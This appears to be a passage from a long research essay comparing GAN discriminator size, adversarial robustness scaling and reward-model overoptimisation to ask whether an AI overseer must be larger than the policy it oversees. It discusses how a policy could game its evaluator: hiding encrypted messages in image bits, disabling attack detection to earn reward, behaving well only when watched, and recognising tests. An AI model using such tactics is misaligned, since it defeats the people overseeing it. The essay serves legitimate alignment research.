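In "A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry", Bubeck and Sellke predicted that good robust models for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the largest robust networks of the time had between 100 million and 1 billion. They reached this range by multiplying ImageNet's 14 million images by an effective dimension in the thousands. One of the estimates they cite puts the dimension at about 40, which would give only 560 million parameters. They warn that such estimates may not suit their theorem, because data squeezed into a small region behave as if they had more dimensions.

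The theorem gives a necessary condition for a smooth fit, but a network of the required size may still not be robust. The condition also does not apply if training stops before the network's error on the data falls below the noise level. Compressing a large robust network into a small one does not help, because Bubeck and Sellke show that the small network faces almost the same limit.

A smooth fit to the training data also does not guarantee robustness on new data. Bubeck and Sellke left open how the two are related, and *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) worked out part of the answer. Suppose that label noise makes an average squared error of 0.25 unavoidable on new data, that a network has a training error of 0.04, and that an attacker can shift its output by at most 0.1. The training error under attack is then at most $(\sqrt{0.04} + 0.1)^2 = 0.09$, but the error on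 new data is still at least 0.25.

The isoperimetry assumption may also fail for real data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the result to any data within a bounded region, without that assumption. More and colleagues summarise the bound as requiring $L$ to grow at least in proportion to $n^{1/d}$. With 60,000 points, this factor is about 3 in 10 dimensions and barely above 1 in 784.

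Neither bound depends on the attacker. The number of parameters that a smooth classifier needs depends on the amount of data and its dimension, and the limit on memorisation in GANs depended on the discriminator's absolute size. If the theorem carries over to evaluators, a policy's size would matter only indirectly, for example because judging a more capable policy requires more varied training data.

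### How slowly robustness grows in image classifiers

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years, largely through bigger models and more training. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how far more computation could take it. They trained 320 classifiers with between 36 million and 266 million parameters, varying the loss, the strength of the training attack and the use of synthetic images. They grouped the runs by cost and fitted a curve to the best result in each group:

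$$\text{robust accuracy} \propto (\text{training compute})^{0.01}$$

With an exponent this small, multiplying the compute by 100 multiplies the accuracy by about 1.05, so a model at 60% would reach about 63%. Model size was among the most useful predictors of robustness, along with the loss and the use of synthetic data. After the researchers added a million synthetic images to the training set, model size mattered more, and the choice of loss and other training details mattered less.

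A power law of this kind would eventually exceed 100%, so it cannot hold for ever. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted a curve that levels off instead. For a network with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ images, their basic formula for the loss is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

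The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the data grow, and $E$ remains no matter how large both become. In a fuller version of the formula, $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the synthetic training images, measured with FID. One check on the compute estimates covered 233 combinations of model and dataset.

Their best model, trained on 500 million samples, set a record of 73.71%. Their curves also indicated that the previous record holder's network was too large for its data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the older network, which had 267 million parameters.

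The fitted curves level off near 90%. To find out why, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best model. Their average accuracy was 90.46%, assuming that people would classify all the other images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that the attack had made the object in 727 of the images unrecognisable or made it look like something else. Without these images, their model scored 79.49% and people scored 96.46%. The gap was about 17 points with or without them. They estimated that closing it by scale alone would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available, even with unlimited training images of perfect quality.

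The record has moved little since then. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed the 186 adversarially trained entries in RobustBench, the main leaderboard for this kind of test. The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.28%, and the newest model dated from 2024. The top model has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best model and adds *MeanSparse* (2024), which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features after training. The latest gain on the leaderboard therefore came without a larger architecture. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a partly random classifier, but that result comes from a version of the attack designed for random models, so it is not directly comparable with the leaderboard scores.

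Making a model robust also lowers its ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, where the attacker may change each colour value by at most 4, the best entry had a robust accuracy of 62.12% and classified 78.8% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 91% for the best ordinary model. Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary one that had the same architecture, or the closest standard one, and found that the robust models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. An evaluator made robust in this way might resist exploitation better but make more mistakes on honest answers.

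Differences in design and training can outweigh differences in size. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists robust accuracies for a range of ImageNet classifiers, all measured on the same 1,000 images:

| Classifier | Parameters | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 26 million | 43.1% |
| XCiT-M12 | 46 million | 47.0% |
| XCiT-L12 | 104 million | 49.6% |
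| ConvNeXt-T | 29 million | 50.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 million | 53.6% |
| Swin-B, trained in 2022 | 88 million | 38.8% |
| Swin-B, trained in 2024 | 88 million | 53.1% |

Within the XCiT and ConvNeXt families, the larger networks did better. But the smaller ConvNeXt matched an XCiT more than three times its size, and two Swin-B networks of equal size differed by 14 points. With 1,000 images, gaps of one or two points could be chance, but the larger gaps here are unlikely to be. Every network is smaller than the low end of Bubeck and Sellke's forecast for ImageNet by a factor of about 100 or more, so the forecast remains untested at the sizes it concerns.

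### Larger gains against weaker tests

Size seems to help much more when nobody searches for the worst possible input. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters. They fitted a straight line to the attack success rate, in per cent, against the logarithm of the number of parameters $N$:

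$$\text{attack success rate} = 141.18 - 13.39 \log_{10} N$$

Attacks succeeded about 13 percentage points less often against a model ten times larger. The fitted line gives a success rate of 42% for a network with 25.6 million parameters and 20% for one with 1.14 billion. Larger models had usually seen more training images as well, but in a fit that included both factors, a tenfold increase in parameters still lowered the rate by 12.5 points, while a tenfold increase in data lowered it by only about half a point.

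The success rate is an average over six categories of test. One randomly changes colours, contrast or brightness, two lay geometric patterns over the picture, and the others use manipulated objects, common image corruptions, and artistic versions of the same subjects. None of the tests used the gradients of the model under attack, and Zimmerli and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. Their trend line describes how well models handle unusual images, which is a different ability from withstanding an opponent that adapts to them. A policy in training adapts to its evaluator, so the steeper gains in this study are probably a poor guide to how much extra parameters would protect a reward model.

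Even on these tests, size was only part of the explanation. Attacks succeeded least often against the largest DINOv2 model, at 10.3%, about 10 points below the trend line. It had learned from 142 million carefully selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web did almost as well. Training on attacked images also had narrow effects. After learning from pictures overlaid with geometric patterns, a small network could handle new shapes and rotations but not new colours.

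### Language models of different sizes

Language models offer a wider range of sizes and a task closer to oversight. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a revised version of work first released in 2024, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned two families of language models into classifiers. The Pythia models had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models had 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The six classification tasks included spotting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, judging which of two answers was more helpful, and judging which was less harmful. Reward models learn from comparisons like the last two.

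Without adversarial training, larger models were often, but not always, more robust. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the success rate rose as model size increased from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters. On the task of identifying the longer of two words, size made no visible difference. Qwen2.5 models showed some benefit from size on film reviews and harmlessness, none on spam, and no clear benefit on helpfulness.

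Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not reveal these differences. The smallest and largest Pythia models both classified at least 98% of unaltered emails correctly. Two candidate evaluators that agree with people equally often may likewise differ a good deal in how easily a policy can exploit them.

The trend was clearer in a test of whether chat models refuse harmful requests, where larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently more robust. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which these models had received and the classifiers had not. Their adversarial training results fit that explanation. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it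 below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in the image classifiers.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, so they learned more from each attacked example. They still needed more computation overall, because each round requires more in a larger network. Small and large models improved in roughly the same proportion, so size did not widen an existing lead.

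The benefit of size also depended on how closely the test attacks resembled the training attacks. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models on attacks that added text at the end of an email, then tested them on attacks that added it elsewhere. When the added text came 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it came at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect any model. A larger evaluator may therefore cope better with slight variations on a trick it has seen, but still fail when a policy finds a different kind of trick.

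### What happens when both sides double their compute

An attacker can also spend more. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, attacks succeeded more often as the attacker used more computation, and the increase was smooth both before and after adversarial training. To compare the two sides, they calculated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against a model that has had a given amount of adversarial training. They plotted both quantities on logarithmic scales, where a straight line means

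$$C_{\text{attack}} = k \, C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}$$

Here $C_{\text{defence}}$ is the computation spent on adversarial training, $s$ is the slope of the line and $k$ sets its height. If the defender doubles its compute, the attacker has to multiply its own by $2^s$ to keep the same success rate. With a slope of 1, the attacker has to double its compute too.

The slope was below 1 for every model size in the comparison. With a slope of 0.5, for example, when the defender doubles its compute, the attacker needs only $2^{0.5} \approx 1.41$ times its previous compute to keep its success rate at 2%. If the attacker also doubles its compute, it has about 41% more than it needs, and its success rate rises above 2%. After ten doublings, when the defender uses 1,024 times its original compute, the attacker needs only 32 times its own.

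Larger models had higher lines, so after the same amount of adversarial training, attacking them took more compute. With a slope of 0.5 and a height of $k = 1$, an attack takes less compute than the defence once the defender has used more than one unit. With $k = 10$, this happens only once the defender has used more than 100 units. A larger model therefore delays the point at which attacking takes less compute than defending, but does not remove it while the slope is below 1. To stay ahead, the defender has to keep enlarging the model as well as training it for longer.

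Howe and colleagues think that attacking a model could eventually take more compute than defending it, if the lines in their plot keep moving upwards as models get larger. That plot shows Pythia models on the spam task, and the slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. The researchers also tested only one defence. A more efficient form of adversarial training, or a combination of defences, might change the slope.

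The attacker in this comparison gains from more search, and its size is not one of the two variables. A small policy that trains for a long time against a fixed reward model could in principle put more pressure on it than a large policy that trains briefly, and a capacity ratio does not reflect this.

### More computation for each answer

A model can be given more computation each time it answers, rather than more parameters. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer under various attacks, without adversarial training for these tasks. In many cases the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although there were important exceptions. Howe and colleagues cite this work as a sign that extra computation at answer time can reliably improve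 robustness, in contrast to the mixed results for size.

Part of the benefit seems to depend on what the attacker can see. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Wu and colleagues found similar gains in smaller open models as long as the reasoning stayed hidden. When the attacker could see the reasoning, longer reasoning made the models less robust because it gave the attacker more text to exploit. This suggests that if an evaluator reasons before giving a verdict, it matters whether the policy's reward depends only on the verdict or also on the reasoning behind it.

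### Superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, a program can be far stronger than every human and still have a weakness that a poor player can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training opponents solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Before each move, KataGo searches through possible continuations, a form of computation at answer time. Even with enough search to make it superhuman, it lost more than 97% of its games against these opponents.

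These opponents had not become good at Go. Human amateurs beat them easily, and KataGo beats human amateurs. On the usual Elo scale, the opponents' 97% win rate against KataGo would put them about 600 points above it, yet they lose to amateurs who rank far below it. No single scale of playing strength can represent all three results. A rating based on ordinary games is therefore a poor predictor of how a program will fare against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

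The opponents had an advantage because they trained against a fixed version of KataGo. In the BigGAN experiments, a generator quickly overwhelmed a discriminator that had stopped learning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested whether KataGo could resist attack if it could adapt too. The three defences were training on specially constructed positions, repeated rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to learn, and a different network architecture. Some of these protected KataGo against known attacks, but none withstood new opponents trained against the defended version.

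Most of the reliable strategies that the new opponents found against the defended Go programs were variations on the original weakness. The programs had learned to handle particular examples without learning the general rule that would have covered the rest. This happened even though Go should be a comparatively easy setting in which to defend a model, since the rules never change, the programs are extremely capable, and they learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to win.

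## What do these results predict for oversight, and where might the comparison fail?

In oversight, the policy is like the generator, and a learned evaluator, such as a reward model, is like the discriminator. FID and the extra discriminators correspond to an independent evaluator, such as a panel of experts or a test with known answers. The five predictions below do not cover programs that check formal proofs, which apply fixed rules and learn nothing.

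### Prediction 1: Under an undersized evaluator, scores rise without real improvement

This prediction comes from Adlam and colleagues' experiments, in which some generators exploited small discriminators. For these generators, the distance measured by the training discriminator did not track quality, although the distances measured by the other discriminators did. The equivalent in oversight would be a policy whose reward keeps rising while its answers do not improve according to an independent evaluator.

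Researchers have to decide which evaluators count as undersized before they see the result, or they could blame any failure on size. A fair test would train copies of one policy against evaluators of several sizes, all trained on the same labels, and also score each copy with an independent evaluator. The independent evaluator need not be larger than the others because the policy never trains against it, as with the auxiliary discriminator in those experiments. The prediction is wrong if the training evaluator's scores and the independent evaluator's scores rise together for as long with the smallest training evaluator as with the largest.

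### Prediction 2: A larger evaluator that keeps learning helps even when the policy is larger still

In Hyun and colleagues' experiments, enlarging the discriminator helped more than enlarging the generator, and the best model's discriminator was smaller than its generator. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) reports a similar gain. With the generator fixed at size M, enlarging the discriminator from size B to size M improved FID from 5.11 to 4.28 after 12 passes through the data.

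Researchers could test this with language models by holding the policy fixed and comparing evaluators that are all smaller than it. If the larger evaluators bring no improvement, the prediction is wrong. If improvement begins only once the evaluator is larger than the policy, that would also support the claim that an overseer must be larger. Each evaluator would need plenty of fresh labels and a learning rate suited to its size, to rule out the overfitting and instability seen in GANs.

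### Prediction 3: The first qualities to go are those the evaluator cannot represent

A discriminator too small to recognise a memorised list of images cannot stop its generator from losing variety. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) describes a similar failure in language. It considers training a question-answering system to imitate a person while a second system guesses whether each answer came from the person or the machine. If the second system understands grammar but not content, the first learns only to write grammatical answers, which may be false.

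Variety is a poor test of this prediction for reward models. A discriminator keeps learning from the generator's current output, so it can mark down an image that appears too often. A fixed reward model gives the hundredth copy of an answer the same score as the first, however large the model is. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the policy that maximises the objective is

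$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If two answers start out equally likely, their scores differ by 1, and $\beta = 0.1$, the higher-scoring answer ends up $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. Even a perfect judge of single answers would reduce variety in this way.

A better test would measure in advance how well the evaluator judges several separate qualities. Suppose the evaluator judges grammar well but factual accuracy no better than chance. If the policy's accuracy declines no more than its grammar during long training, the prediction is wrong.

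### Prediction 4: A larger evaluator without adversarial training can still be exploited

KataGo lost to opponents that human amateurs could beat. On one task, Howe and colleagues found that larger classifiers were easier to attack than smaller ones until the models were adversarially trained. A large reward model trained only on ordinary answers should likewise give high scores to some bad answers. Even a smaller policy should be able to find them if it searches for long enough.

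One policy's failure to find such answers would be weak evidence against the prediction, which is only that exploitation is possible. The evidence would be stronger if several different policies, each given far more search than it needs to exploit a small evaluator, all failed to raise the large evaluator's score without also writing better answers. In that case, size alone would have given enough protection for practical purposes.

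### Prediction 5: An evaluator that stops learning eventually fails at any capacity ratio

When Brock and colleagues froze BigGAN's discriminator, the generator immediately overwhelmed it. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, raised a related concern about reward models in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Training changes the kind of answers a policy writes, possibly faster than developers update the reward model.

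Failure here means that the independent evaluator's scores stop rising and then fall while the training scores keep rising. Predicting that a frozen evaluator will fail at any size ratio goes well beyond the evidence, because nobody in these experiments froze a discriminator a hundred times larger than its generator. A very large evaluator might delay failure so long that it would not matter in practice.

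The prediction is wrong if the independent scores stay at their peak through much longer training against a frozen evaluator, provided the policy is free to change. A strong drift penalty could keep the policy so close to its starting point that it never reaches the answers the evaluator misjudges.

### No sample of correct superhuman work

All five predictions assume that oversight resembles adversarial training, but the two differ in several ways. A discriminator receives real images in every batch, while an overseer of superhuman work often has no correct answers to compare with the policy's, which makes oversight harder.

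Human answers could serve as the real examples, as in the imitation scheme that Taylor and colleagues considered. But a generator that succeeds at this task only matches people. If it wrote an answer better than any person could, the discriminator could classify it as not human, and training would push the generator away from such answers.

A reward model avoids that limit by learning from people's opinions of the policy's own answers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this is not enough for tasks that are hard to supervise, because people may approve of wrong answers. As an alternative, it considers training on easier tasks that people can check and relying on good behaviour to carry over to the harder ones. Developers would then have to predict how well it carries over. The problem is smaller for tasks where the right answer eventually becomes known, such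 as weather forecasting.

### Scores instead of gradients

A generator learns from its discriminator's gradients, but a policy usually receives only a score for each answer. This makes oversight easier, because the policy needs more trial and error to find a flaw in its evaluator.

For a picture with 49,152 colour values, one backward pass through the discriminator shows how a small change in each value would affect the score. Someone who could see only scores would need 49,153 evaluations to estimate these effects, one for the original picture and one for each changed value. Text adds another obstacle because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount.

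The protection is limited because a training run produces many answers, and if one exploits a flaw by chance, its high score makes similar answers more common.

Training on human feedback has also been more stable than GANs might suggest. Leike had thought it reasonably likely to fail, since GANs took several years and many researchers to stabilise, but it worked fairly well even in early experiments with video games. In later work on language models, developers have often held the reward model fixed while the policy learns. This avoids the instability of two networks reacting to each other, but it has the weakness described in prediction 5.

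### What happens when an evaluator rejects everything

A perfect discriminator can leave its generator without a gradient. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem when every answer gets the same score. In a basic version of the method, the policy's parameters move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $b$ is the average score for the prompt. Answers with above-average scores become more likely, and those with below-average scores become less likely. If the evaluator gives every answer a zero, then $r - b$ is zero for all of them and the policy learns nothing. If the objective includes a drift penalty, the penalty is the only force left, and it pulls the policy back towards its starting point.

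Suppose the evaluator passes or fails each answer, and the policy writes 16 answers to every prompt. The chance that a prompt teaches the policy nothing because all 16 fail depends on how often an answer passes:

| Chance that an answer passes | Chance that all 16 fail |
|---|---|
| 10% | 19% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

Low scores do not in themselves harm training, because only each score's difference from the average matters. A policy learns as much from scores of −5 and −7 as from scores of 7 and 5. An overseer with very high standards can therefore still train a weak policy if it gives partial credit or starts with easier prompts.

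### Tools, time and access to the policy

An overseer can run a program, search a library or spend a week on one important answer, whereas a discriminator normally processes each sample once, with no outside help. These options make oversight easier, but their cost limits how often they can be used. If a careful judgement costs ten times as much as writing the answer, a developer who wants to spend equal amounts on both can check only one answer in ten.

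An overseer may also have access to the policy's internal states, whereas an ordinary discriminator judges only the finished sample. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it, and expects people to combine the two when they evaluate AI systems.

Such access can matter far more than size. In Chen and colleagues' construction, if the cryptographic assumption holds, no discriminator of feasible size can recognise the output of a pseudorandom generator. But a small program given the input bits can rerun the generator and compare the results. A policy's internal states are much harder to interpret than input bits, so the advantage in oversight may be smaller. If the policy's reward depends on what the overseer finds in those states, training may also change them in ways that hide the fault.

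### A policy that models its overseer

A GAN generator has no information about its discriminator except the gradients it receives, but a language model has learned a great deal from human writing about how people check work and what they tend to overlook. A capable policy could use this knowledge to predict which faults its overseer would miss, without discovering them by trial and error. It might also behave well only when it predicts that someone will check its work. Both possibilities make oversight harder and weaken the protection that comes from giving the policy only scores.

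In a later essay, *Alignment is not solved*, Leike describes early signs that Anthropic's models could recognise when they were being tested. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the company found and removed a training dataset that had caused much of this awareness. The resulting model was less aware of tests and behaved better. Leike's best guess was that test awareness accounted for only a small part of the improvement in measured behaviour that year. This guess concerns models whose work people could still read and understand.

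### The informed oversight problem

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, argued that a more capable overseer would not be enough to solve these difficulties, because some faults are easier to commit than to detect (the informed oversight problem).

Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that writes novels and a more intelligent human who judges them. The system could copy an existing novel and disguise it with a simple rewriting scheme. The judge would spot the copying at once with the two books side by side, but may have to check every novel ever published to find the one the system copied. Greater intelligence doesn't give the judge that information.

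In their other example, one system draws pictures of cats, and a second has to make sure that the pictures contain no secret messages for a third party. In an honest picture, the least significant bits of the colour values would be random. The first system can replace them with a message that also looks random because it is encrypted with the third party's public key. Without the private key, the second system has no effective way to tell the two kinds of picture apart, even if it is more intelligent than the first. It could still overwrite those bits with random ones, which would destroy any message hidden there, so an overseer can sometimes prevent a fault that it can't detect.

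Christiano later gave the example of an agent that defends a computer network. If the overseer rewards it whenever no attack is visible, the agent can earn the reward by disabling whatever would reveal an attack. Even an overseer that watched every bit crossing the network would also have to understand what the bits do. In Christiano's account, the overseer needs to know everything relevant that the agent knows. This is stricter than being more capable overall, since the agent may have learned patterns from its training data that the overseer never noticed.

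The overseer could reject every action it doesn't understand, but this would also rule out useful ones. A developer who insisted on this rule might end up with a much less useful system than a competitor's. The rule is also hard to apply, because every action has some consequences that nobody foresees.

Christiano suggested training the system to submit a report with each piece of work. For a novel, the report might list the books it draws on, and the system would earn credit for an informative report even if the report lowered the novel's score. Taylor and colleagues point out that nobody knows in general what form such reports should take. A list of books would reveal plagiarism but not a hidden message, and a report designed to reveal either one might miss a fault that nobody had thought of.

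Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes making the penalty larger when detection is less likely. Suppose a hidden fault gains the agent 1 point and the overseer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of detecting it. With a penalty of 2,000 points, the agent loses an average of 2 points per fault, which is more than it gains. If the true chance of detection is only 1 in 10,000, the average loss falls to 0.2 points, which is less than the gain. With the same penalty, an honest agent would lose an average of 1 point per answer if the overseer made one false accusation for every 2,000 honest answers.

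Saunders assumes that the agent understands how the penalty works, which matters because the agent would rarely be penalized. The scheme also needs a way to estimate the chance of detection and a set of possible hints that always includes at least one that would expose the fault.

### Is judging easier than producing?

If judging takes much less ability than producing, a small evaluator may be enough to oversee a large policy. In a 2022 essay, the best-known defence of this view, Leike argues that people with AI assistants would then have an advantage over a policy about as capable as the assistants, and could use that advantage to train systems for harder and harder tasks.

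Some of the evidence comes from computer science, where most researchers believe that many problems take far more computation to solve than a solution takes to check (the conjecture that P ≠ NP). Leike also argues from everyday life, where people compare phones they could never build and football fans can see which team is winning. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a Sudoku takes a long time to solve but very little to check.

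Of Leike's examples, peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, is the closest to research. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more to write, and its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. In an experiment, two separate committees made the same decision on 77% of papers, but committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Both committees can also be wrong when they agree.

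Leike acknowledges that judging work is sometimes harder than producing it. Signing your name is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising the result as one. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to judge than honest work. For example, an AI system could plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it. Reviewers may also be unable to run code they suspect is dangerous, in which case Leike suggests that rewriting it could be easier than finding a flaw in it.

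Critics say that these examples come from tasks where checking is already easy. The conjecture that P ≠ NP concerns problems whose solutions are quick to check by definition, so little follows from it about other problems. As a counterexample, they point out that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program does. Defenders reply that an overseer can accept only programs that obviously stop. The critics answer that a hostile author could write a program that seems to meet this standard but never stops.

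Software security shows the disagreement more clearly. Suppose a program has 1,000 places where an attacker could hide one flaw, and a reviewer has time to examine 100 of them. If the reviewer recognises the flaw 90% of the time when examining the right place, the chance of catching it is only 9%. If an AI assistant points to the right place, the chance rises to 90%. Defenders think the assisted case is the relevant one, because overseers would have such assistants. Critics doubt that people can always follow a correct criticism, and cite jury trials, where lawyers point out errors in each other's arguments and jurors still reach unreliable verdicts.

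Critics and defenders also disagree about how much the lack of clear counterexamples proves. Critics say people would not notice flaws too subtle for them to recognise, so not having seen any is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. Defenders propose looking for flaws that take 10 or 100 hours to recognise even after someone has pointed them out. In software, an actual attack can show whether a flaw is real.

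The harder case for Leike's view is a policy that makes accurate judgments it cannot justify. A model might reliably identify prime numbers without being able to give any evidence that they are prime. Leike would have the overseer reject code that depends on this intuition, even if it is correct. This prevents a dishonest model from inserting a bug, but it also rejects correct work, and people may have to do some tasks themselves.

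In his later essay, Leike is more optimistic about current models but reports little progress on difficult tasks without clear measures of success, despite research during much of 2025. He says that overseeing systems whose actions people can't understand is still an unsolved problem. His plan is to build an AI researcher only about as capable as human ones, so that people can still read and check its work, and have it work out how to align more capable systems. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* is less confident about such checks. In most fields, later research or practical experience exposes mistakes that reviewers miss, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

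## What happens when a language model is trained against a learned judge?

Experiments with language models can test the five predictions more directly than work on GANs can. In most of these experiments, the judge stays fixed while the policy learns. Researchers also check the policy against an independent standard, such as a larger model's ratings or the known answers to mathematics problems.

### A gold reward model in place of people

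It would cost too much to have people rate a policy's answers throughout training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The models they used are now old, but later studies have copied the design:

1. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters writes pairs of answers to the same prompts.
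2. The gold model, which is the InstructGPT reward model with 6 billion parameters, marks the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. A "proxy" reward model with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learns from 90,000 of these labels.
4. The policy's answers are pushed towards high proxy scores, and the gold model rates the results.

Gao and colleagues applied the pressure in step 4 in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, without a drift penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. To measure how far each method moves the policy from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

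$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

which is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as the policy favours answers that used to be rare. For best-of-$n$ sampling it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. They defined the distance $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence and found that two simple formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

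The score starts at zero and is measured in standard deviations of the gold model's scores. The coefficient $\alpha$ represents the benefit of optimising the proxy, and $\beta$ represents the damage that builds up with distance. Gao and colleagues fitted both separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of a drift penalty. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

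### Where the gold score peaks

The gold score peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the derivative is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}$$

and the gold score there is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning, the derivative is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$. Setting it to zero gives $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, so the peak is at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

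with a gold score of $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$ sampling. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, not fitted values. The peak is at $d = 2$, where the KL divergence is 4, and it takes about 147 answers per prompt to get there:

| Answers per prompt | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
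| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table because adding answers to a set can't lower its highest proxy score.

Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because of answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better because this was true in its training data, then keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy would not be enough to explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise were normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy score and never decline.

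### Changing the size of the reward model and the policy

In reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every reward model, and $\beta$ fell steadily as the reward model grew. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, again for illustration, the gold score peaks at 0.90 when $d$ is about 4.5. If a larger reward model lowers $\beta$ to 0.15, the gold score peaks at 1.55 when $d$ is about 10.3. A modest reduction in $\beta$ lets the policy train much further before the gold score starts to fall. In best-of-$n$ sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly with the reward model's size.

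This supports prediction 1, that scores rise without real improvement under an undersized evaluator. The ratio of evaluator capacity to policy capacity ranged from 0.0025 to 2.5, and the coefficients followed smooth trends across that range. If an evaluator had to be larger than the policy, we would expect them to change abruptly near a ratio of 1.

Gao and colleagues also compared the policy of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, using a reward model of 12 million. The larger policy wrote better answers from the start and had less to gain, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The results were similar with a reward model of 3 billion parameters. Making the policy five times larger did not make exploitation worse, which suggests that the reward model's absolute size mattered more than its size relative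 to the policy. But this comparison covers only two policies. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the trends may not hold for models that can.

The amount of data mattered too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training on the same 2,000 four times didn't. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the number of comparisons. It also cites evidence of the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

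### Story-writing policies with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

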